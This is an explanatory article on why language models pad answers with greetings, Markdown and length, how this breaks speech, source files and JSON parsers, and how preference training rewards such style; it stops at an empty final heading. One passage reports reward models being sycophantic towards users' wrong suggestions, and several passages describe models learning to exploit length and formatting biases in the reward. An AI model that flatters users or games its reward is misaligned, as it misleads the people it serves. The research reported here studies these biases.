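# Chat-style verbosity and formatting in code, speech, short answers and API output

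## What the habits are and what happens to them outside a chat window

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The number of tokens in an answer largely determines how long it takes and what it costs. Most people use these models through a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where they type a question and read the reply on a screen. The replies are long and broken up by headings and bullet points, and they tend to open with a pleasantry and close with an offer of more help. These habits often work well enough on a screen, but they also appear when the same models write code into files, talk to callers through a synthetic voice or pass data to other software.

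The maker of a chat application has already decided how the text will look. An API (application programming interface) gives access to the model without the application. A developer's software sends text in and gets text back, and the developer decides where that text goes next. It may go to a chat window, a terminal, a loudspeaker, a file or a parser, any of which is called a rendering surface. The developer can describe the surface in a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Without some such description, the model has little information about the surface because it can't observe it.

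The formatting is usually Markdown, a set of plain-text marks that John Gruber published in 2004. Two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, a hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, a hyphen makes a bullet, and a line of three backticks (a code fence) opens or closes a block of code. Some programs turn these marks into formatting, and others show the marks as typed. The October edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes Markdown the default unless someone specifies otherwise. However, in *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the company's prompting guide, according to which GPT-5 in the API leaves Markdown out of its final answers by default because a developer's application may not be able to display it.

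### The habits

Some of the habits concern layout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method behind much of this style, shows two answers to the question of how to sleep better. An early language model answers in one sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The richer, essay-style answer has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list for every day, a one-line rule for people who want something simple, and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Essay-style answers often include bold phrases and emojis too.

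Other habits are a matter of wording. A preamble is text before the requested content, such as "Sure, here is the code". *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) gives "Great question!" as a typical example. A hedge is a qualification that tells the reader nothing, such as OpenAI's example "there's no one-size-fits-all solution". Qualifications that report real doubt are not hedges in this sense, and OpenAI asks for them. A closing offer is a final line such as "let me know if you need anything else", and a recap repeats what the answer has just said.

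For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled each span of text in 500 answers to mostly factual questions. The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text and irrelevant material 18%. The conversational extras that people complain about made up only 5.2%, while additional helpful information (about 21%) and explanation (11.5%), which a reader might well want, together made up about a third. The ten models all date from 2024 or earlier, and much of the irrelevant text came from two model families, so these shares don't describe current systems. In about 19% of the answers, the minimal answer did not come first, mostly because conversational text preceded it.

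### One answer in five places

Borisov and colleagues built a benchmark, YapBench, out of prompts for which a short answer is enough. One of them asks for a line of Python that splits the string s into words. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear, and here it is nine characters long: `s.split()`. A chat-style reply (this one is invented, but the type is common) might run:

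    Sure! Here's how to split a string into words in Python:

    ```python
    s.split()
    ```

    **How it works:**

    - With no arguments, `split()` cuts on any whitespace.

    Let me know if you'd like more examples! 😊

That is about 200 characters, nine of which do what the prompt asked.

The reply looks fine in a chat window, which shows the code in its own box without the fences, "How it works" in bold, and the hyphen as a bullet. An experienced programmer copies the code and skips the rest, but a beginner may find the line about whitespace helpful.

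Many coding tools print their output in a terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands. Unless the tool converts the Markdown, the reader sees the marks as plain characters, with backticks above and below the code and asterisks around the heading. This is untidy, but anyone who uses a terminal can read it.

Speech is harder because removing the Markdown isn't enough to fix the reply. Deepgram, a company that sells speech software, warns in its guide to *prompting voice agents* that a text-to-speech engine reads the word "important", with its bold marks, as "star star important star star". Agora, another vendor, writes that some engines skip the marks while others pronounce them. If the engine pronounces them, the caller hears a greeting, several backticks, the name of a programming language and then the code. *Ready to Speak* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2026) lists symbols,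 abbreviations, raw web addresses and compact numbers among the things that suit a page but not a voice. The minimal answer, `s.split()`, is mostly symbols, so it is wrong here too. A person on the phone would probably say "call split on the string, with nothing in the brackets".

Suppose a tool saves the reply directly as a Python source file. Python checks the grammar of the whole file before running any of it, and "Sure! Here's how to split a string" is not valid Python. The greeting causes a syntax error on line 1, so the correct code on line 4 never runs. If someone deletes the greeting, the code fence causes another syntax error.

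The last destination is a JSON parser. JSON is a notation that programs use to exchange data, and a parser is the software that reads it. An application might need `{"code": "s.split()"}` so that it can extract the value and use it. If the reply starts with "Sure", a strict parser reports an error at the first character, even if valid JSON follows, because no JSON value can begin with S.

In a terminal, the damage is cosmetic. Extra text wastes time and money everywhere, including in the chat window. Borisov and colleagues list the time spent reading and scrolling, electricity use that rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, and API bills charged by the token. These amounts are trivial for one reply but not for a service that handles millions of requests. A caller listening to a reply also can't skim an extra sentence. In a source file or a parser, extra text stops the program, and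 its length hardly matters. "Sure!" breaks a parser as thoroughly as two pages of essay, which in a chat window would only try the reader's patience. When the program stops, the problem is at least visible. If the software stores whatever text comes back, nothing fails, and "Sure! Here's your product description" can end up on a shop's website.

### Preference training

After its first round of training, on a very large body of text, a model tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a 2024 model at this stage, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

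Those later stages begin with demonstrations. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token, which teaches it to respond in a question-and-answer format at all. Then come comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

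P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, and r(x, a) is the reward model's score for a as an answer to x. P is the probability that a judge picks a over b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−t), maps any number t to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the judges made.

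The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score has meaning only relative to another. It doesn't include the judge's reasons either, so the training data look the same whether a judge picked an answer for its correct code or its tidy bullets. However, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that both human judges and GPT-4 leaned towards longer answers, bold text and lists.

Next, developers optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a saved reference copy of the model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from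 the copy's. Developers include the penalty because the reward only approximates what people want, and a model optimised too hard for it can score well while its answers get worse.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the baselines Thonet and colleagues use, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against the reference copy. DPO relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so whatever swayed the judges can still affect the trained model.

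Training through a reward model is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes preference training as now one of several components, alongside demonstrations and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. He attributes style largely to the preference stage, so that is the obvious place to look for the source of the habits, although demonstrations also teach formatting and may be partly responsible.

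### When a format is misapplied

To misapply a format is to use one that may be right in chat in a place where it serves the reader or the program worse. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer asks for only a basic HTML form, "with no markdown formatting". The right response is the bare code, because the developer's software may insert it directly into a file, and OpenAI marks the same code with "Sure!" added as a violation. If the request is identical but leaves out "with no markdown formatting", OpenAI marks the reply with "Sure!" as good and the bare code as bad. The right format depends on where the output is going, so it can't be determined by counting formatting marks.

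The opposite mistake can also happen. LiveKit, which makes tools for voice agents, warns developers to apply speech rules only to what the agent says aloud. Otherwise, an agent told to spell out numbers may save a customer's address as "one hundred twenty three Main Street". In the forum thread about GPT-5, developers whose software displays Markdown were annoyed that they had to keep asking for it.

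Long answers can be appropriate. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a guide for scoring verbosity from 0 to 4, in which only answers that repeat themselves get a 3 or 4. A long answer in which every part adds something new and useful gets a 2, and scorers are not supposed to penalise code blocks, structured lists or step-by-step instructions. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks that need detail to their benchmark so that it does not reward answers that are too short. Even in speech, where brevity is normally safer, OpenAI counts a four-sentence reply as a violation in an example where the user asks for the causes of the First World War in detail.

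## How preference training comes to reward length and formatting

A judge can see at once that a 300-word explanation of a tax rule is long, has headings and covers several cases, but has to look up the rule to know whether the explanation is correct. Length is therefore a convenient sign of thoroughness, and often a fair one, because an answer that covers more cases needs more words. Lists and bold phrases also help a hurried judge find the main points. These explanations are plausible but unproven, since the data don't include the judges' reasons.

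There is some indirect evidence that asking judges about specific qualities may weaken their preference for formatting. In UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, GPT-4 rated each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *From Lists to Emojis* found weaker format preferences there than in datasets where the judge only picked the better answer, perhaps because the specific questions drew attention to the content.

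Keeping only the choices that several raters agree on doesn't necessarily remove bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case filtering for agreement leaves it in the data. For example, raters who are all in a hurry may all pick the tidier answer.

Judges' preference for longer answers varies widely between studies. For *PARIKSHA* (2024), people and language models compared answers in several languages. The models picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and people did so slightly more often. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 almost always picked the longer answer when the difference in length was large, although the researchers caution that the longer answers may have been better. *Peering Through Preferences*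 (2023) found no preference for longer answers in its own feedback data.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reward model's score is the quality of the answer plus 0.5 points for every 100 words. Answers A and B are equally good, but A is 200 words longer, so its score is one point higher. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(0.5 × 2) = 1/(1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73

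With 400 extra words, A would win 88% of comparisons. With 200 extra words, it would still win 62% if its quality were half a point worse than the other answer's, and the two would be level if its quality were a full point worse.

A 73% win rate may not sound extreme, as B still wins more than a quarter of the time. However, optimising a language model against the reward doesn't reproduce the judges' proportions. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that best satisfies the training objective (expected reward minus β times the KL divergence):

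π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference copy gives answer y to prompt x, and π* is the same probability after ideal training. Dividing the expression for A by the expression for B shows that ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β). When β is 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by 2.7, which matches the judges' 73 to 27. When β is 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and when β is 0.1 it is about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the example shows how a mild preference among judges can become a near-certainty in the model.

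### Length in early experiments

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that answers grew longer during RLHF, but they mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the growth by training Llama-7B, a small model of that period, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack consists of technical questions from StackExchange, with preferences based on upvotes, and the team used 100,000 pairs. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a model wrote under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful. Training raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

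The reward also rose. To measure how much of the increase came from length, the team sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If the model had learned to write better answers, answers of about 120 tokens should have scored higher after training than before. On WebGPT, higher rewards within bands accounted for only 2% of the gain, and the rest came from a shift towards longer answers. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit.

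Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures nothing but length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when the answer is exactly L tokens long, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Models trained on this reward beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons respectively. Models trained with the real reward models did so in 58%, 58% and 63%.

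The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models standing in for people, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may favour longer answers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when the team took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the results on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those of the length-trained models but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. The team hypothesises that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to write more descriptive text to reach the target length. If so, even a reward for length alone can improve content a little.

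The preference data only slightly favoured longer answers, which were preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet when the reward models scored several answers to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Reward models seem to learn length more easily than other aspects of quality. On most training pairs, they never scored the two answers very differently. When they did, they usually gave the longer answer the higher score, which also explains the great majority of their confident mistakes.

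Balancing the data so that longer answers had no advantage removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack. But on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* covers seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". The researchers first counted these in existing datasets. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative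 openings, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

Counts like these can't show what caused the choice, because a better answer may also be longer and more heavily formatted. The researchers removed each pattern from answers that contained it, producing 200 pairs per pattern that were otherwise identical. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge or reward model favoured the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win. A score of 50 means the pattern made no difference overall. GPT-4 Turbo is a general chat model acting as a judge, and the rest are open models trained on preferences.

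| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
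| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

Two of the list figures are doubtful because the paper's own breakdown of wins and ties works out to 71 for GPT-4 Turbo and 82 for Zephyr.

Bold text helped with every model except Zephyr. Scores for emojis ranged from 97% for Skywork-Critic to 15% for FsfairX, so a reward model can also penalise a chat habit. The researchers link some of these differences to training data. Correcting one bias doesn't automatically correct another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several biases, but not format bias. Its score for bold was 77.5, down from 95.5 for FsfairX, while its score for lists was 84, up from 68.5.

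Formatting can outweigh content. In one case, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and preferred the slightly more rigorous one. When researchers added only bold formatting to the other calculation, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. The researchers give only two such cases, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

The next experiment tested how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. From about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, the team removed the examples that contained the pattern under test and trained a reward model on the rest. It favoured bold text in 57.5% of test pairs and lists in 51%. Then they added pairs in which only the preferred answer had the pattern. Adding roughly 500 such pairs for bold text (0.7% of the data) raised its figure to 88%. The same proportion of list pairs raised the figure for lists to 77.5%, and even 0.14%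 (about 100 pairs) raised it to 71.5%.

The team then used a reward model with both planted biases to choose answers or to train a language model. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%, even though the language model itself was unchanged.

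Training had a larger effect. The starting model, which had seen only demonstrations, used bold in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. In ordinary DPO, the reward model ranks one batch of the model's answers, and training uses the best and worst of them. This raised bold to 4.2% and lists to 44.8%. In iterative DPO, the updated model writes a new batch for each round, so any formatting it has picked up appears in the next batch and can earn more reward. After three rounds, with the same total number of scored answers, bold had reached 26.9% and lists 55.6%. PPO raised bold to 22.7% and lists to 46.9%.

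These models did improve in other respects. With iterative DPO, the win rate on a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval rose from 10% to 33%. The effect also occurs without planted examples. An earlier published model, trained by iterative DPO from the same starting point on ordinary preference data, used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%.

### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and one from AllenAI were at or near the top of their field. The fifth, from 2023, uses an older design, DeBERTa.

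To test for length bias, the team used school mathematics problems, whose final answers are easy to check. Each problem had a correct solution of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184. The team also had a language model pad the correct solution to about 477 words. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column shows the results after a correction that Fein and colleagues propose.

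| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded solution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were about the same length, so its 84% on padded solutions must come from the padding. The four newer models tend to favour shorter solutions instead. AllenAI's model scored a shorter wrong solution above a longer correct one in about 44% of cases. Fein and colleagues suggest that the cause is training data that developers had curated to stop reward models from favouring long answers.

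Newer reward models don't always score short answers higher. On RewardBench2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompt, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose somewhat with length (a correlation of 0.27, against 0.61 for DeBERTa). The longer answers there may well be better, since the correlation doesn't control for quality.

Other biases persist. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding the same phrase to correct answers cut accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Training with these reward models would therefore discourage expressions of real doubt. The reward models were also sycophantic, siding with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases on questions they could otherwise get right.

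Two of the biases were new findings for reward models. One was position bias, meaning that accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list of choices. The other was sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models, with scores rising or falling according to how typical an answer was of, say, a Llama or Qwen model. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for some models it was between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative. Many open preference datasets contain a lot of text from these model families, so a reward model may learn to reward a familiar style in itself.

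The proposed correction works inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model turns the answer into a long list of numbers, h. The team averaged h over padded correct solutions and over concise ones, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which padding moves the numbers. They then removed that component before scoring:

h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

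The length correction requires no retraining. For most of the models, it brought accuracy on padded solutions much closer to accuracy on concise ones (see table), and average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections worked for expressions of doubt and partly for position. They did not work for sycophancy, where removing harmful agreement also removed useful agreement, and the team doubts that such a simple correction would work for model style. The team tested the length correction by selecting among candidate answers but did not train a language model with it. Training might cause other problems, since Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a model's answers shorter but also overconfident.

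### Bias or real preference

People may choose longer answers for the extra information in them rather than for their length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) addresses this possibility by separating "information mass", the amount of information in an answer, from "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length. Collecting more ordinary comparisons wouldn't settle the question because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, many different reward functions fit the same preference data. A reward for length can therefore look just like a reward for something that usually accompanies length. Telling the two apart requires experiments that change one without changing the other.

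The effect of formatting on a reward model's score is fairly easy to isolate. *SteerRM* (2026) subtracts the score for a plain-text answer from the score for a Markdown version with the same content, so any difference comes from the formatting. Length is harder to isolate because shortening an answer usually removes content. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that instead tests whether reward models favor style over correctness. It has three versions of each answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted than the correct one, so a reward model that relies on style does badly.

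Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from completeness by testing five language models as judges on two kinds of pair. In 50 pairs, one answer was a copy of the other, padded with filler to about 2.8 times the length. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was cut off at about 40% of its length. All five judges favoured the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, so they could recognise completeness. On the filler pairs, the share of choices for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to zero (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer (−0.12). For at least three of the judges, part of the preference for length remained when the extra words added nothing. All five are older models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash,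 wrote the filler.

Soumik also compared Markdown with plain prose that had the same content. On the same scale, the preference for Markdown was between +0.40 and +0.76 for four judge models and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 60 human judgements, 57% could easily be chance, but the gap between people and most of the models is large.

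*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison between preference models and people. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or jargon, while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The preference models, which included reward models and chat models acting as judges, chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, so people must have preferred most of the lists too.

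The models chose the padded version in about 60% of pairs, and their choices differed from people's much more often for padding than for lists. Across all five features in the study, human preference fell slightly as the feature became stronger (an average correlation of −0.12), while reward-model preference rose (+0.36).

The objection is partly right. People often choose longer answers for their content, and many like lists when they read on a screen. But they don't always favour the longer, more formatted answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and had at least as much Markdown.

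*From Lists to Emojis* argues that adding formatting is much easier for a model than improving an answer's content. If both raise the score, training can push formatting well beyond the amount people liked in the original comparisons, even when their preference for lists was genuine.

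## Why habits learned in chat appear in other interfaces

Much of the public data for preference training comes from chat. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. All of its prompts, including those about programming, come from ShareGPT or WildChat, two collections of people's conversations with chat assistants. Answers to the programming prompts average about 2,100 characters and usually combine code blocks with explanations. Annotators had instructions to check that the code had enough comments to be readable. When they chose between two such answers, they were choosing text to read on a screen.

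*FMBench* (2026), a benchmark for Markdown output, starts from a similar assumption. It treats Markdown as the standard format for chat assistants, partly because different programs can display it consistently. Markdown does display properly in most chat windows, but not in speech or in a Python file.

### A reward with no term for the surface

The reward r(x, y) has no term for the rendering surface, s, although the quality of an answer depends on the surface. Let u(x, y, s) be the quality of answer y to prompt x on surface s. A reward model that learns from comparisons on several surfaces can at best learn something like the average:

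r(x, y) ≈ E_{s ~ p(s | x)}[ u(x, y, s) ] = Σ_s p(s | x) × u(x, y, s)

Here p(s | x) is the share of comparisons, for prompts like x, that judges made with surface s in mind. E is the expected value, the average weighted by those shares. If 95% of the comparisons come from chat, an answer's quality in chat has 95% of the weight in its score. Training then favours the answer with the best average, even when the output will appear outside chat.

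Suppose a user asks for a line of Python that splits a string. In this example, with hypothetical scores, the chat-style reply is one point better than the bare code in a chat window but ten points worse in a parser. If 95% of comparisons use chat and 5% use a parser, the chat-style reply still scores higher on average, by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points.

Parser failures count for even less in real comparisons, because a judge who only picks a winner doesn't record how badly the other answer failed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply with a one-point lead wins 73% of chat comparisons. If the chat-style reply loses every parser comparison, it still wins about 69% overall. That corresponds to a lead of 0.82 points, however badly the reply fails in the parser.

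A system prompt can describe the interface, for example with the line "your output goes straight into a Python file". That line is part of x, so a reward model could learn to score bare code higher when it appears, but only from comparisons in which similar information affected which answer won. Without such comparisons, the chat-style reply still scores 0.82 points higher, whether or not the prompt includes the line.

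The language model may still respond to the line, because the reference copy may have learned that Python files contain bare code. Suppose the line makes the reference copy 100 times more likely to write the bare code than the chat-style reply. By the formula for ideal training, the reward multiplies the odds of the chat-style reply by exp(0.82 / β). When β is 0.5, that is about 5, so the bare code is still much more likely. When β is 0.1, it is about 3,600, which makes the chat-style reply 36 times more likely than the bare code. A cue that works after light preference training can therefore stop working after heavier training, unless that training also taught the model to respond to the cue.

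All this assumes that companies' private data resembles the public data. Developers of commercial assistants may also collect comparisons from voice products and coding tools, which would change the weights.

### Other possible sources of the habits

Chat habits could also come from other parts of a model's training. The table lists four rival explanations, with preference training last for comparison.

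| Source of the habits | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Markdown in the pretraining text | Models write Markdown before any chat training |
| The style of human-written demonstrations | The habits appear after demonstrations, without any preference training |
| Imitation of other chat models | A model picks up the particular style of the model whose answers it trained on |
| Deliberate developer defaults | Style differs between developers and can change abruptly from one version to the next |
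| Preference training on chat comparisons | Length and formatting increase at the preference stage, possibly beyond the level in the training answers |

More than one of these can be true. A developer who wants Markdown by default might, for example, write it into the demonstrations.

### Markdown in the pretraining text

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, points out that much of the text used in pretraining, the first round of training, comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people write in Markdown. Developers add more Markdown when they prepare training data. The pipeline behind *AICC* (2025), a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens, converts HTML web pages mainly to Markdown.

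To see whether a model has the habit before chat training, Freeburg had two versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten everyday topics. The base version, which had only been pretrained, produced 28 headings, bullets and other Markdown features in about 8,200 words. The chat-tuned version produced five in about 9,200 words. Later training reduced the Markdown in this case, but ten essays per version from one small model are not much evidence.

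Other results point the other way. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues replaced everything except the Markdown in models' texts with a placeholder, then trained classifiers to identify which of four models had written each text. The classifiers were right 77.7% of the time for chat-tuned models and 38.5% for their base versions, compared with 25% for guessing. Sun and colleagues suggest that base models mostly write plain text. However, the base models were continuing web text while the tuned models were answering chat prompts, which could explain some of the difference. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was worse than the base version at predicting text overall but better at predicting markup and conversational phrases.

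Pretraining evidently teaches models to write Markdown, but later training can make them use more or less of it. Pretraining is also a weak explanation for preambles and closing offers, which are rare in software documentation.

### Demonstrations and imitation

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of what chat training changes. The researchers had a chat model answer questions. At each token of an answer, they gave the base version the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three.

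The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic. They included "Thank", "Hello", the "Great" of "Great question", the "Here" of "Here are some", the "1" that starts a numbered list, and the beginning of "Remember", which introduced a closing summary. Tokens in refusals and safety warnings also shifted often. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank soon after.

These percentages probably understate the effect of chat training on the whole answer, because a change to a few early tokens can determine the style of everything that follows. The base model predicted each token from the chat model's preceding text, so once an answer had begun with "Great question", a chatty continuation was already likely.

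Lin and colleagues compared three chat-tuned models with their base models. Llama-2-chat was trained with both demonstrations and RLHF, while Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct were trained only with demonstrations. All three showed similarly small shifts from their base models, often on the same words, so demonstrations alone can produce much of the chat style. Even training may be unnecessary, because strong base models matched or beat some chat-tuned models in the team's evaluation when given a prompt with three sample answers that affirmed the question, listed items in detail and ended with a summary.

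If demonstrations can teach the style, it matters who wrote them. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on answers from the chat-tuned Llama model and another copy on answers from the chat-tuned Gemma model. The classifier could tell these copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. A model can therefore inherit another model's style without preference training of its own. Imitation can't fully explain the style, though, because the first model in the chain had to get it from somewhere else.

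*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, across their training stages. The models answered 263 open-ended prompts, from which any requests for a particular format had been removed. Differences in their use of headers, openings and closing lines became pronounced after the demonstration stage and grew further by the end of training, while their use of lists became more similar in density. The study measures how much the two models differ, so it doesn't show whether either one used more headers than before. The base versions are also hard to compare with the later stages because they needed sample answers in their prompts.

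### What preference training adds

Preference training can push a habit beyond anything in the data. In a controlled experiment, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained a small chat-tuned Llama model with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had more bold section headings, and the model learned to write more of them. This can work even when the preferred answers have fewer headings than the model already writes, since a pair with three headings against two still favours the answer with more. Reversing the pairs or using answers with equal numbers of headings did not produce the increase. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers instead increased the number of headings only if those answers had more than the model's own.

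Training on demonstrations therefore moves a model towards the style of the examples, whereas training on preference pairs moves it towards whatever features are more common in the preferred answers. This fits the results in *From Lists to Emojis*, where training against a biased reward led a model to use bold text often, though it had hardly ever done so before. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) also reports that Tülu 2 models generally wrote longer answers after DPO, and in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), ordinary DPO lengthened answers by 10% to 40%.

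Together, the checkpoint studies suggest that demonstrations are enough to establish a chat style and that preference training can then exaggerate parts of it. How much each stage contributes will vary with the data. Llama 3.1's Markdown count fell after chat training, so exaggeration is not inevitable.

### Developers' choices

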